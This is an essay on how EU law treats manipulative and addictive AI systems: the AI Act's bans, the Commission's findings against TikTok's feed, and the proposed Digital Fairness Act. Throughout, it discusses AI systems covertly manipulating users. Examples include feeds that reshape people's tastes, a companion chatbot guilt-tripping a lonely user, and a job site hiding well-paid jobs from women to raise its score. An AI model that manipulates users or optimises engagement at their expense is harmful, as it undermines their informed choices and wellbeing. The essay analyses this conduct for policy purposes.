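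Some manipulation is also lawful. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant, but it is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply. Samantha, the smoker who agreed to hypnosis, wouldn't object, but someone who never agreed might, because the Act lets a company influence people covertly as long as it does them no significant harm. Ricardo's news site, which hinted that reading broadly would make him sexier, would be lawful too.

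Privacy World is right that the Act may permit manipulation for a user's own benefit. The lack of harm explains this better than the provider's good intentions do, because a well-meaning provider would still be liable if its hidden technique hurt people badly.

### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities. According to EPR, a European network of disability service providers, the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is distorted behaviour and significant harm. But a regulator doesn't have to identify a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

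The guidelines give the example of a game that analyses how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use. The child's understanding that she is playing a game is no defence. A girl who was hooked on a video app at six would have a better case under this ban than under the one on manipulation, provided that an AI system had exploited her age.

The man who moved to a new town and started using a companion app would have a weaker case. Loneliness is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and he may be neither disabled nor poor. A regulator could argue that his isolation is a specific social situation, but the Act's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. He would probably have to rely on the first ban. A chatbot's guilt trip might well count as a manipulative technique under that ban, but an extra 40 minutes of chat is unlikely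 to count as significant harm.

### Decisions, behaviour and wants

While the Act was still a draft, Matija Franklin, who together with Ashton had argued that recommenders should learn people's meta-preferences, tried to define the Act's key terms with Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman. In their 2023 paper, *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, they argued that legislators had left the central concepts vague. They drew on incentives, intent and covertness to define manipulative techniques, much as Carroll and colleagues had. They also proposed that a decision is informed only if the person understands the choice, has accurate information, is free from manipulation and understands how the AI system is influencing her.

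The last two requirements cause problems. If a decision must be free from manipulation to count as informed, it would be circular for a regulator to prove manipulation by showing that decisions were uninformed. And almost nobody understands how a feed influences them, so under the fourth requirement nearly every decision people make on a feed would count as uninformed. That requirement would have to be weaker, perhaps that people know the main way the system is changing them.

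Franklin and his colleagues' most important proposal was to extend the Act's protection from behaviour to preferences, because the two influence each other. The final text still refers to behaviour and decisions. Software that changes what someone wants could therefore fall outside the ban, since that person may then make informed decisions to get it. The guidelines narrow this gap a little, since according to the Future of Privacy Forum they extend the ban on subliminal techniques beyond practices that influence decision-making. But the article requires an impaired decision, so a regulator would still have to prove one.

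There is a case for leaving preferences out of the ban, because a regulator would otherwise have to establish what a person would have wanted without the system, and the researchers who simulated recommenders found no neutral baseline for that. A decision is easier to date and to compare with an alternative. But a ban that leaves out preferences gives the least protection to people whom a system has influenced most thoroughly.

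### A feed and a catalogue under the test

We now consider how Article 5(1)(a) would apply to the video app that gave an interview fan a taste for prank clips, and to the town library whose borrowers came to like its donated westerns.

| Condition | The feed | The catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguable, if training kept the pranks because they changed his taste | None if a donor's taste explains the films |
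| Distortion | Probable, since he now watches different things | Doubtful, since any library limits what people borrow |
| Impairment | Doubtful, since he knows what each clip is | Unlikely, since borrowers can see the whole list |
| Changed decision | Yes, by the standard of his old taste | Perhaps, since they might have borrowed comedies |
| Harm | No | No |

Neither breaks the ban. The feed comes closer, but a taste for pranks is not significant harm. The guidelines reach a similar conclusion about a music platform that detects listeners' moods and suggests songs to match, while limiting depressing ones. This law would not help the woman who lost her love of long albums.

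Suppose the feed leads a girl from cookery to videos about extreme dieting, and she becomes ill. Harm is now easy to show, but her lawyer still has to identify an impaired decision. She knows roughly what each video will contain when she taps it, so the best candidate is her decision to keep using the app. She makes that decision without knowing that the app is changing what she looks for. The Act's wording leaves open whether staying on an app counts as a decision.

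A narrow catalogue could also break the ban if the narrowing were hidden and did serious damage. For example, a job site's software might stop showing well-paid jobs to some women, because women who don't see them give up on such work and apply for more of the other jobs, which raises the site's score. Their lower ambitions would be adaptive preferences. But the women couldn't make informed decisions, because they wouldn't know what they were missing, and they would lose a lot of money. The ban would probably not apply if the site openly advertised only low-paid jobs, even though the women might adapt in the same way.

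### Amendments and penalties

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, adding two prohibitions that took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that they cover software that makes sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent and software that makes child sexual abuse material. Legislators inserted them after the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and Jarovsky reports no change to the ban on manipulation.

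A company that breaks any of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a fine for manipulation, which may be partly because national authorities were slow to get ready. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by the Chinese financial news service Yicai.

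Despite the lack of fines, the ban may have led some companies to drop a technique on legal advice. Unlike a warning, a ban can also protect people who never notice that anything is influencing them. But a regulator has to find the manipulation first, and this law gives companies little reason to look for it themselves.

### TikTok and the duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, does give companies such a reason. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them. The Commission can therefore act against a platform for failing to assess these risks, without proving that it manipulated any particular person. The agency behind Pongo Peach could not use its ignorance as a defense under a rule like this.

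The Digital Services Act also has a rule closer to the AI Act's ban. Article 25 forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair free and informed decisions. It applies even if the interface causes no significant harm and uses no AI. However, it doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers, which excludes many commercial tricks.

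In February 2026 the Commission used the duties on risk against TikTok, issuing preliminary findings on its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticizes the company for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and for offering screen-time tools that users could easily dismiss. The Commission wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

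The Commission then issued preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on the "For You" feed on 6 November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that when a user shows interest in a kind of video, the feed recommends more of it, which can be harmful if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. The Commission objects to the effect of seeing hundreds of videos about, for example, what someone eats in a day, even though a single one may be harmless.

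The investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm, which is plausible for a case about risk. To show that the feed promotes sad videos because they change what people want, they would have had to run the retraining test. The Digital Services Act doesn't require them to show this, so even a final decision against TikTok wouldn't establish that its feed manipulates anyone.

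TikTok may have had better evidence than the Commission of what its feed does to people. Martin describes an internal review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had withheld from a control group of about 10% of its users changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A 16-year-old American who killed himself in 2022 had been in that group. Comparing such a group with other users can measure a feed's effects.

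The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. This would change the system's objective in a way similar to the re-ranking that reduced anger in the experiment by Milli and colleagues. It would help the man who can't resist videos he detests, but less so once a feed had changed his taste, because he would then ask for the videos himself.

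The November findings are not final, and TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker), which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the findings also matter for other very large platforms with similar feeds.

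### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive from which the AI Act took its test. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after the act entered into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Article 10 of the proposal would ban every trader with an online interface from making it deceptive or manipulative, which would close the gap that the Digital Services Act left for commercial tricks. Ten practices, such as fake notifications, would be unlawful in all circumstances, so a regulator would not have to argue about anyone's state of mind.

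*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This would make it easier to identify a decision by the girl with the dieting videos than it is under the AI Act. Her lawyer could argue that she decided to stay on the app without knowing what it was doing to her. The proposal would also recognise vulnerability that comes from personal circumstances, which might help the lonely man, but only if his circumstances were grave enough to impair his judgement.

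For addictive features, the Commission chose a weaker remedy. Services would have to let users switch off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or can reasonably be expected to (Stanciuc (2026), *Digital Fairness Act*). A company therefore couldn't avoid the duty by saying it never meant to addict anyone, but the features could stay on until the user acts. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects that the Commission considered and rejected turning them off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital rights group, adds that 58% of consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. These respondents already favored new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public wants.

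The stronger argument for keeping autoplay off by default is that new users can decide whether they want it before it has had any effect on them. If it starts on, users can switch it off, but they make that choice after the habit has formed. Someone who has used autoplay for years may want it because she has used it for so long.

Neither default changes what the software is optimized for. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement, so a company that loses autoplay still has a reason to look for a substitute. The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, would go further for children by forbidding platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. The word "solely" leaves platforms some room, since they could add one other signal and give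 it almost no weight. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that these two proposals are the first to put the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.
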